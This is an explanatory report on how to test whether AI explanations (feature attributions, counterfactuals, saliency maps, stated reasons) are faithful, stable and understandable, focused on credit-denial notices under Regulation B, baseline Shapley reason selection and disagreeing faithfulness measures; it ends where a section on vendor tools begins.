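# Test plans for validating AI explanations in credit, medical and hiring decisions

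## What a test of an AI explanation has to show

Banks, hospitals and employers use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, what a scan shows and which applicants get an interview. A model learns from past cases to turn the facts about a new case, called features, into a score or category. Many models combine features in ways too complex for anyone to follow, so their output often comes with an explanation, such as a list of reasons, a heat map or a few sentences of rationale. Explainable AI is the research field that builds tools to produce these explanations.

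An AI's explanation can be wrong, like any other output. For example, a model may refuse a loan because of high card balances while the letter to the applicant gives a short credit history as the reason. Reading the letter does not reveal the mismatch, so testers have to experiment on the model. A test plan specifies these experiments, and the results that would count as failure, before the system goes into use.

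### High-stakes decisions and who relies on the explanation

Some automated decisions need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, exempt a system if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it anyway. Their examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where mistakes can kill but a long record of use presumably justifies the trust. Lending, diagnosis and hiring qualify for neither exemption. A wrong decision can deprive someone of a home, a treatment or a job, and no one can fully specify what makes a decision right. For instance, a lender may want its model to be fair but be unable to turn every kind of unfairness into a rule that software could check.

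European law makes similar distinctions. The General Data Protection Regulation has rules on fully automated decisions with "legal or other similar significant effects", as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) put it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The EU's newer AI Act sorts systems by risk and lists credit scoring and recruitment among its high-risk uses. The main duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, after a sixteen-month extension reported by Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

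Four groups rely on AI explanations. Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand why it was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. The professional making the decision, such as a doctor, loan officer or recruiter, needs grounds for following or overruling the model in a particular case. Validators, the specialists who check a model for the organisation that will use it, look for patterns across thousands of cases. Regulators look for such patterns too, checking from outside whether the organisation has obeyed the law, for example by not letting sex or ethnicity drive its decisions.

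An explanation that serves one audience may fail another. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations, uses a hiring system as an example. It matches counterfactuals to job applicants, and feature rankings to hiring managers and watchdogs. For auditors, it drops the question of whether explanations improve joint decisions, but still asks whether they are accurate and stable and cover enough cases. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds that a layperson may accept a less accurate explanation if it is shorter, but an engineer looking for a fault would not.

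### Four forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. For a refused loan, it might assign −30 points to recent missed payments, −12 to credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) and +5 to income.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have agreed at £45,000. Under their definition, the explanation gives the output that results when the named variables change and all others stay constant. Ideally, the change is the smallest that would alter the decision, but they accept that several different counterfactuals may help more than the nearest one, because people can change some facts about themselves more easily than others. A lender can provide such explanations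 without disclosing how its model works internally.

A saliency map is a heat map over an image, meant to show which regions influenced the output. On a chest X-ray, it might highlight the lower left lung, but the viewer has to work out what that means. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a map that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but gives no information about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

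Stated reasons are the explanations a language model writes for its own decisions, such as "This candidate ranked lower for lack of management experience." The model generates that sentence the same way it generates any other text, which does not guarantee that management experience affected the ranking.

### How LIME and Shapley values produce attributions

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of two common methods of computing attributions. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features removed or replaced, and runs the complex model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the resulting scores, counting copies more heavily the more similar they are to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example,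 a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it.

LIME's weighted sum approximates the model only near the case being explained. If the model behaves irregularly even there, the sum will match it badly, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure the misfit and show it to the user. Someone also has to choose how close to the case counts as near, and Moshkovitz and colleagues object that LIME leaves unclear what that setting is supposed to control. Because LIME draws its altered copies of the case at random, two runs on the same applicant can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to this noise, and a lender can check by running it again on the same applicant.

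The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP. Let F be the set of all features, S any group of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) the score when only the features in S are present. The share of feature i is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

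The bracketed term is what feature i contributes when it is added to the group S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore gives feature i's average contribution over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Suppose a score starts at 0 and depends on two features. Feature A alone adds 1, B alone adds 2, and both together add 5. If A comes first, it contributes 1 and B contributes the remaining 4. If B comes first, it contributes 2 and A contributes 3. Averaged over the two orders, A receives (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and B receives (4 + 2)/2 = 3. The shares sum to 5, as they must. Together the features add 2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this surplus equally.

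Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the shares sum to the output, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. The proof does not specify what "absent" means. A credit model cannot run with the income field missing, so the tool has to fill it in with incomes drawn either from applicants in general or only from applicants who resemble this one in their other features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two choices give the same values only when the features are statistically independent, unlike, for example, income and credit limit.

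The choice of comparison matters even for the simplest model. Suppose a score drops by half a point for each percentage point of credit utilisation, and an applicant stands at 60%. The applicant loses 10 points for utilisation compared with an average applicant at 40%, but 17.5 points compared with a reference applicant at 25%. Both figures are correct, yet they could rank utilisation differently in a list of reasons. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes a ranking should publish the assumptions with it.

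### Faithfulness, stability and understandability

Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did on a given case. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for treating it as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and someone who looks hard enough will always find a case where it fails. No one can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, for example by altering the features an explanation names and checking how the model's score changes. These measures rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem.

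An explanation is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter changes, such as a random seed or a trivial detail of the application. Someone has to decide which details are trivial and how much two explanations must differ to count as different.

Understandability is whether the people who receive an explanation can draw correct conclusions from it, measured by what they do. A conclusion is correct here if it follows from the explanation. Faithfulness is whether the explanation is true of the model. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish understandability from perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can capture but which may differ greatly from actual understanding.

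An explanation can be faithful, stable or understandable without being either of the other two. A lender's model might apply one set of 300 weights to incomes below £30,000 and an unrelated set above. If the lender sends applicants the exact weights, listed under internal variable codes, the explanation is completely faithful. But applicants cannot understand the codes, and two applicants whose incomes differ by £2 may get entirely different lists. If the lender instead prints "composite index Q7 below tolerance" on every refusal, whatever the model did, the explanation is stable but mostly false and meaningless to applicants. A third explanation might give a missed payment in March as the reason for refusal. Applicants would understand what they need to do differently, but the model ignores missed payments, and a second run of the explanation tool gives income as the reason instead.

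Passing a test of one property is therefore no evidence that an explanation has the others. Stumpf and colleagues want the technical checks done before any user study, which is sensible because there is little point in studying how well applicants understand a false reason.

### Why plausibility is a poor substitute for faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. It is easy to measure. A developer can ask experts whether a heat map looks reasonable, or compute how much the map overlaps an area a radiologist has outlined. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation.

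Plausibility compares the explanation with what a person would have thought, but the model may have worked quite differently. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. They consider a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

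A plausibility test can also penalise useful explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data supported this explanation, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd because the model relied on irrelevant words, but a viewer who saw only the explanation could not have been sure of that. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI* that a strange heat map may come from a bad model, a bad explanation or both.

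Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the model when they see highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have no connection with what the model used. A faithful explanation can also fail to help users. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention counterfactuals that describe a model's behaviour exactly but recommend a change of age or race.

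Plausibility can still be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may not be required when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output, and the imaginary highlighter would be enough for that. But a letter giving the reasons for a refusal and a validator's report both contain factual statements about the model, so they need faithful explanations.

### The parts of a single test

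A test needs a claim specific enough to be shown false, such as "The refusal depended on the two reasons given", rather than a vague one like "The explanation helps trust". To make the claim testable, the tester must also settle the cases, the comparator, the measure, the pass threshold and what to do if the explanation fails. The table shows an invented test for a lender alongside a design by Stumpf and colleagues, in which nurses decide which patient gets an available intensive care bed.

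| Part | Credit refusals (invented) | Intensive care (Stumpf and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The two reasons named are ones the refusal depended on | Explanations help nurses pick the most urgent patient |
| Cases | 500 recent refusals, half of them near the cut-off | A series of choices among ten patients, with the model right in 80% of them |
| Comparator | Two features picked at random from the same application | Nurses who see the model's ranking without an explanation |
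| Measure | Share of refusals that turn into approvals when both features take the reference applicant's values | Share of correct choices, also reported separately for right and wrong model rankings |
| Pass threshold | At least 70%, and 30 points above the random features | None |
| Action on failure | No letters based on the tool until a repaired version passes on new cases | None |

Selecting the test cases by a rule protects against choosing examples that flatter the explanation. The wrong rankings in the intensive-care design provide similar protection, because an explanation that persuades nurses to follow the model will look helpful whenever the model is right.

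The comparator is the result an explanation must beat, and almost any explanation can beat a weak one. In Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, online participants practised chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves. Some got no explanation, some got an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous") and some got a useful one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Shymanski, Brue and Sen conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, so beating "no explanation" on a satisfaction survey proves very little. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using explanations written by people as the comparator, which are much harder to beat.

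The missing entries in the right-hand column are normal for research, where the aim is to compare methods. An organisation about to put a system into use has to fill them in before it sees the results. Otherwise, someone who wants to launch the system can pick a threshold that the tool already meets.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by the people and tasks involved. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses software to compute a stand-in for quality, such as the number of features in an explanation. Human-grounded evaluation has lay people do simplified tasks, such as predicting the model's output from an application and an explanation, or saying what would have to change for a different output. Application-grounded evaluation, which costs the most, has real users do their real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses.

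Results from the cheaper levels of testing need to be checked against the more expensive ones. A computed score is evidence of usefulness only if someone has checked that better scores go with better work by people, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain of metrics that are "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". Simplified tasks have the same weakness. Liao and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others in which success at predicting a model's output was a poor guide to success in real tasks. But not every property has to be tested at every level. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge faithfulness, it should be measured with software, as should most of stability. Understandability is the one property that has to be measured with people.

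Few papers on explainable AI report tests with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms for human testing in the title or abstract. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested people. The search will have missed papers that mention a user study only in the main text, but the team says that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%.

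Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. An earlier review of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five had evaluated with users. The share depends heavily on which papers are counted, but testing on people is far from the norm in all of these surveys.

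Existing studies are often small or superficial. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report how many participants they had, and some relied on two or three experts. Many did little more than ask a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation was explainable. In medical imaging, Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, cite a review in which studies averaged 8.3 participants and the largest had 21, though they found two larger studies, with 60 and 77. In a group of eight, one person's answer changes the result by 12.5 percentage points.

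Limited evidence suggests that practice outside the journals is much the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Four had run a user study, eight had either not checked faithfulness or had assumed it, and fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

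## Credit denials: which reasons belong in the notice

An American lender that refuses someone credit owes them an explanation, called an adverse action notice, which states the principal reasons for the decision, such as "length of credit history" or "too many recent inquiries". The same duty applies when a lender worsens the terms of an existing account or refuses to raise a credit limit. The lender can send the reasons at once or tell applicants they have a right to ask for them.

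When a model only adds up points, the lender can find the reasons for a denial by comparing the applicant with someone who passed and listing the features with the biggest differences in points. Newer models let features interact, so high utilisation may count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against someone else. Several lists of reasons can then look accurate, and the lender needs grounds for choosing one.

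### The legal standard

The duty to give reasons for a credit denial comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the notice may cite only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat these sentences as a legal requirement of faithfulness. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the interpretation, complying with it in good faith protects lenders from civil liability under the Act.

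Under the interpretation, a lender may select the reasons by any method that gives accurate ones, and does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation gives two methods as examples. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and identify the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

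The two methods can produce different main reasons for the same denial. Suppose an applicant earns 20 points for credit history and 30 for utilisation. Applicants just above the pass mark average 35 and 38, so the applicant falls further short on credit history (15 points) than on utilisation (8 points). The averages for all applicants are 28 and 45, which makes utilisation the larger shortfall (15 points, compared with 8 for credit history). A lender that gives only one reason could name either and still be following an official example.

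According to Shanklin and colleagues, the law's history shows two purposes for the notice. Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, and it wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short so that they could improve their finances or correct mistakes in their records. The reasons must be true of the model to deter discrimination, but truth is not enough to educate applicants, because a true reason can still direct them to something that would barely change the result.

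### The rules since 2025

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty applies to algorithms. In the first, from 2022, it told lenders that using technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" was no excuse for failing to comply (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The second, from 2023, covered lenders' use of the regulation's sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" in a notice quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

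The circulars explained a duty that exists without them, so withdrawing them did not end it. The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026 did not end it either. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule, effective from 21 July, removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could break the law through its unequal results, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic remain. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began one lawsuit against the rule in May, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a second, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

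A notice can be accurate even when the decision is unfair. The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A notice that named rental history would correctly identify what the model had used, but the applicant could not tell from it whether rental history was a proxy for a protected characteristic.

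### From a score to a list of reasons

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting reasons in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure starts with a model that predicts the probability p that an applicant will default. The lender refuses anyone whose p is above a threshold. The calculations use the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because credit models usually have a simpler form on that scale. A default probability of 25% corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and higher log-odds mean higher risk.

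First, the lender groups related features into factors. The researchers' demonstration model has ten features, including two measures of debt, two of utilisation, three of missed payments and two of inquiries (requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit record). Grouping turns these into five factors that an applicant could recognise. It also keeps the software from changing one measure of missed payments without the other two, which could create a record unlike any in the training data, where the model's output is unreliable.

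Next, the lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve. This applicant can be real or constructed, and the lender can use the same one for every refusal or a different one for each.

The third step uses baseline Shapley to divide the gap in log-odds between the two applicants among the factors. In this version of the Shapley value, an absent factor takes the reference applicant's value. The formula is the same as in the previous section, with factors in place of features. The score v(S) is the log-odds of a hybrid applicant, who has the refused applicant x's values for the factors in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The shares therefore add up to the gap between the two applicants. Five factors require 2⁵ = 32 hybrids, and Nair and colleagues consider the method practical for up to about 20 factors, or roughly a million hybrids.

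Finally, the lender names the factors with the largest shares. Nair and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, setting the refusal threshold at a 25% predicted probability of default. They reversed credit age so that higher values meant more risk, then placed their reference applicant at the 75th percentile of every feature. This applicant had a default probability of 1.6%. They explained the refusals of two applicants, whose predicted default probabilities were 29.4% and 85.8%.

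| Factor | Share for the 29.4% applicant | Share for the 85.8% applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.93 (59.4%) | 1.79 (30.2%) |
| Inquiries | 1.17 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 4.48 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.13 (3.9%) | −0.33 (−5.5%) |
| Utilisation | 0.02 (0.5%) | −0.02 (−0.3%) |

A two-reason notice would list credit age and inquiries for the first applicant, and missed payments and credit age for the second. Without grouping, the second notice would list the same problem twice and omit credit age, because the two largest single features were the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue in the past year (31.3%) and the total amount overdue (28.9%). Credit age was third at 26.5%.

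A group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*), so a lender cannot get the same result by running ordinary SHAP software on the separate features and adding up the numbers. In the table, missed payments received 4.48 as a group, while the three separate features totaled 4.55. The difference is small here but could reorder a close ranking.

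Nair and colleagues also place conditions on the model itself. Its predicted risk should never fall as missed payments rise, because no notice could sensibly explain a decision based on that pattern. They object to models that score in steps because two applicants with almost identical records can fall on opposite sides of a step, and the gap between their scores doesn't shrink however close the records get. Models that combine decision trees have this flaw, although the steps may be small when there are many trees.

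### Three measures of faithfulness that disagree

Any division of the score gap into shares would add up to the gap, so the sum does not prove that the lender has named the right factors. A validator needs a separate measure of faithfulness. Of the many in the research literature, Shanklin and colleagues compare three closely. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score in favour of the decision it made, which for a refusal can be the log-odds of default. R is the set of features that the explanation names, and φ is the list of numbers in a feature attribution.

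Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts changes in the score:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^{2}\Bigr]$$

The tester randomly draws a set of amounts, I, by a declared rule and subtracts them from the applicant's features. The predicted fall in the score is φᵀI, the sum of each feature's attribution (φ) times the amount subtracted from that feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

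Sufficiency measures whether the named features can support the decision on their own:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Here x^R is the case with only the named features kept. A low value is good because it means the score hardly falls when the other features are removed.

Comprehensiveness measures how much the decision depended on the named features:

$$\mathrm{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

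To measure comprehensiveness, the tester removes the named features and keeps the rest, and a high value is good. Researchers devised sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text, where a tester can delete words, but a lender has to substitute the reference applicant's values. The invented credit test in the previous section was a form of comprehensiveness, since it replaced both named features and counted how many refusals turned into approvals.

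The three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four features, each either present or absent. The score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then score three attributions, counting the two features with the highest numbers in each as the named ones.

| Attribution | Named features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
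|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution best. Attribution A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so A has the worst sufficiency. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant when removed one at a time, but removing both lowers the score by 19, so C has the best comprehensiveness even though it has the worst infidelity.

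This model behaves reasonably. Adding a feature never lowers the score, which is how a lender would want adverse entries to affect predicted risk. The researchers designed the example to show that reversals can happen, so it can't be used to estimate how often they do. They also cite earlier studies in which measures of faithfulness disagreed.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues break any such measure down into three choices. The tester chooses the comparisons, meaning the altered cases to run through the model. The assessment sets what kind of response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation turns the results of all the comparisons into one number, for example by averaging them. In symbols,

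$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

where e is the explanation, ν supplies the comparisons ω, ℓ assesses each one and 𝒜 combines them.

The researchers rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some measures differ only in their comparisons. Comprehensiveness removes all the named features at once, whereas the area over the perturbation curve disturbs the top feature, then the top two, then the top three, and averages the falls in score. Both reward a large fall. Other measures differ in their assessment. One rewards any large change in the score, up or down, while comprehensiveness rewards only a fall.

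Shanklin and colleagues argue that these differences arise because each measure tests a different claim, not because of measurement errors that more data or better software would remove. A list of features can mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. Numbers attached to the features can be predictions of how the score would change or just a ranking. Someone has to decide which claim an explanation makes before anyone can test whether it is true. The argument covers measures that alter a model's inputs, but not tests that retrain the model without certain features.

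A tester can justify the choices by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. For credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues apply these grounds to the comparisons and leave the assessment and aggregation to future work. The official interpretation gives some help with the assessment. A notice contains no numbers, so infidelity can test the attribution behind it but not the notice itself. The requirement to describe factors "actually considered or scored" fits comprehensiveness best, because replacing a factor that the model ignored would leave the score unchanged. The ban on omitting a principal reason favours sufficiency, which worsens when an important factor is missing from the list. A lender could reasonably report both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

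One measure would be useless for checking the Wells Fargo procedure. Shanklin and colleagues worked out which measure of faithfulness the procedure implicitly maximises. It can be written for a notice N that names k factors:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(N)=\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\Bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Bigr)$$

The tester repeatedly picks a random group of factors and replaces the applicant's values for them with the reference applicant's. For each group, the tester records how far the score fell and what fraction of the notice's factors were in the group, then correlates the two across all groups. If the tester draws the groups using a particular weighting derived from the Shapley formula, the notice with the highest correlation is always the one listing the factors with the largest baseline Shapley shares. A procedure that chooses factors by those shares would therefore pass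 this test every time, however little its notices helped applicants.

### When two factors count only in combination

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which dividing a joint effect produces a questionable notice. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. In total, the applicant's log-odds are 9.5 higher than the reference applicant's.

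Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect of 4 equally between credit history and utilisation, so each gets 2. Missed payments still get 3 and inquiries 2.5, so a two-reason notice lists those two. Yet bringing utilisation alone to the reference level would remove the entire joint effect and lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either of the listed problems would. If the credit bureau had recorded utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

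Shanklin and colleagues show why one remedy, ranking the factors by how much the score would fall if each one alone took the reference value, can also fail. Some models apply a penalty when either of two factors is adverse. If both are, correcting one leaves the whole penalty in place, so a ranking by single corrections attributes none of it to either factor. If the 4 points in the example were such a penalty, baseline Shapley would still give each factor 2, because whichever factor enters first adds 4 and the other adds nothing.

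| Factor | Baseline Shapley share under either rule | Fall if corrected alone, penalty requires both | Fall if corrected alone, either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two models thus produce identical shares and notices, although the applicants need different advice. Correcting utilisation is the best single step under the first rule, but it has no effect under the second unless the credit history also improves.

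Ranking by single corrections also goes wrong under the first rule if the notice has room for two reasons. The notice would name credit history and utilisation, but replacing both lowers the log-odds by only 4, the same as replacing either one alone. Replacing missed payments and inquiries lowers them by 5.5, and replacing utilisation and missed payments lowers them by 7. Comprehensiveness is therefore higher for a pair that neither ranking would choose. Sufficiency is highest for the Shapley notice, because missed payments and inquiries on their own account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points, more than any other pair.

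Splitting the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points in full for two factors. Shanklin and colleagues reply that this advantage justifies the notice only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. Regulation B does not define the phrase that way, and the aim of helping applicants find errors is a reason against that reading. They leave the question open. Meanwhile, a lender can look for the problem, because baseline Shapley already computes the hybrids needed to test single corrections. Validators could count the refusals in which correcting one unnamed factor would have led to approval.

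### Choosing the reference applicant

All of these calculations depend on the reference applicant. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly use someone with the best or nearly the best value of every feature, and suggest that a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant, which shows the smallest change needed. The search for this point can be limited to features the applicant can change. They see drawbacks to this option because the line between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and a lender may struggle to explain why different customers faced different comparisons. The procedure works with any of these references, and the researchers do not recommend a particular one.

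Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, which means comparing a refused applicant with applicants who only just qualified. A notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved someone, and this comparison shows where that person fell short of qualifying. One of the two official examples also uses applicants who only just qualified.

The Wells Fargo demonstration compared its first applicant with a very safe borrower. The applicant's log-odds were −0.88 and the threshold was −1.10, so the applicant missed approval by 0.22. The reference applicant's log-odds were −4.12, and the procedure divided the whole gap of 3.24 among the features. About 93% of that gap lay between the approval threshold and the reference applicant. Credit age might still come first with a reference closer to the threshold, but the published shares do not establish that.

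Even when a refused applicant is compared only with applicants near the pass mark, the choice of which ones can change the reasons. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov tested this on simulated credit records. They ran five simulations of 300,000 records each. Every record had six groups of features, and they set the true risk of default by formula. In each run they trained a model made of many small decision trees, set it to refuse the riskiest 20%, and explained 400 of the refusals.

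Two methods compared each refused applicant with 50 approved ones whose log-odds were no more than 0.3 below the cut-off, and averaged the baseline Shapley shares over the 50. One method picked the 50 at random from this band. The other picked those most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sorted both records into the same final branch.

Switching from the random group to the similar group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. The most common change, for 11% of applicants, was from missed payments to revolving credit, which covers card balances, limits and utilisation. Errors in the model mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the comparison groups fixed and replaced the model with the true risk formula, the leading reason changed for 6.8% of applicants.

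The researchers describe one applicant in detail because the change was especially large in that case. This person used 53% of their available card credit and had an account more than 90 days overdue.

| | Random group near the pass mark | Most similar group near the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation in the group | 53% | 27% |
| Members with an account 30 or more days overdue | 54% | 100% |
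| Share of missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share of age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The top reason for the denial depended on the comparison group, even though the applicant and the model stayed the same. The random group used as much of its credit as the applicant did, so utilisation could not explain the gap and missed payments ranked first. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, so the main remaining difference was utilisation, and revolving credit ranked first. Both problems raised the applicant's true risk in the simulation. Both groups also satisfy the argument for a reference near the pass mark, so that argument does not favour either. The official example is closer to the random group, since it refers to the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score and does not mention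 similarity.

The second reason would also be a problem. Against the random group, the age of the credit file had the next largest share, so a two-reason notice would cite it to someone whose oldest account was more than 24 years old. An applicant would probably think this was a mistake, but the model was not at fault. Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the risk formula so that an older file raises risk when utilisation is high, and the share computed from that formula was almost the same, at 0.46. Against the similar group, "revolving credit" would need more work before it could go into a letter, because its share covers balance, limit and utilisation together and does not show which of them to name.

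These results come from invented data, so the figure of 32% may not hold for a real lender's applicants. A lender can check by computing its notices against both groups and counting how many change. It should fix the rule for choosing the group before it sees any reasons, because staff who chose afterwards could pick whichever reason was hardest to contest.

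## Seven companies' explanation tools tested on the same credit models

A lender can buy software that picks the reasons for a refusal, or build its own from free packages such as SHAP and LIME. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research group, worked with two Stanford professors to test a range of these tools on the same models and the same refused applicants. Blattner and Spiess (2023) report the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial tools against lending rules. Their paper updates a version from April 2022, so it describes the tools as they were then, and vendors have had more than three years to change them.

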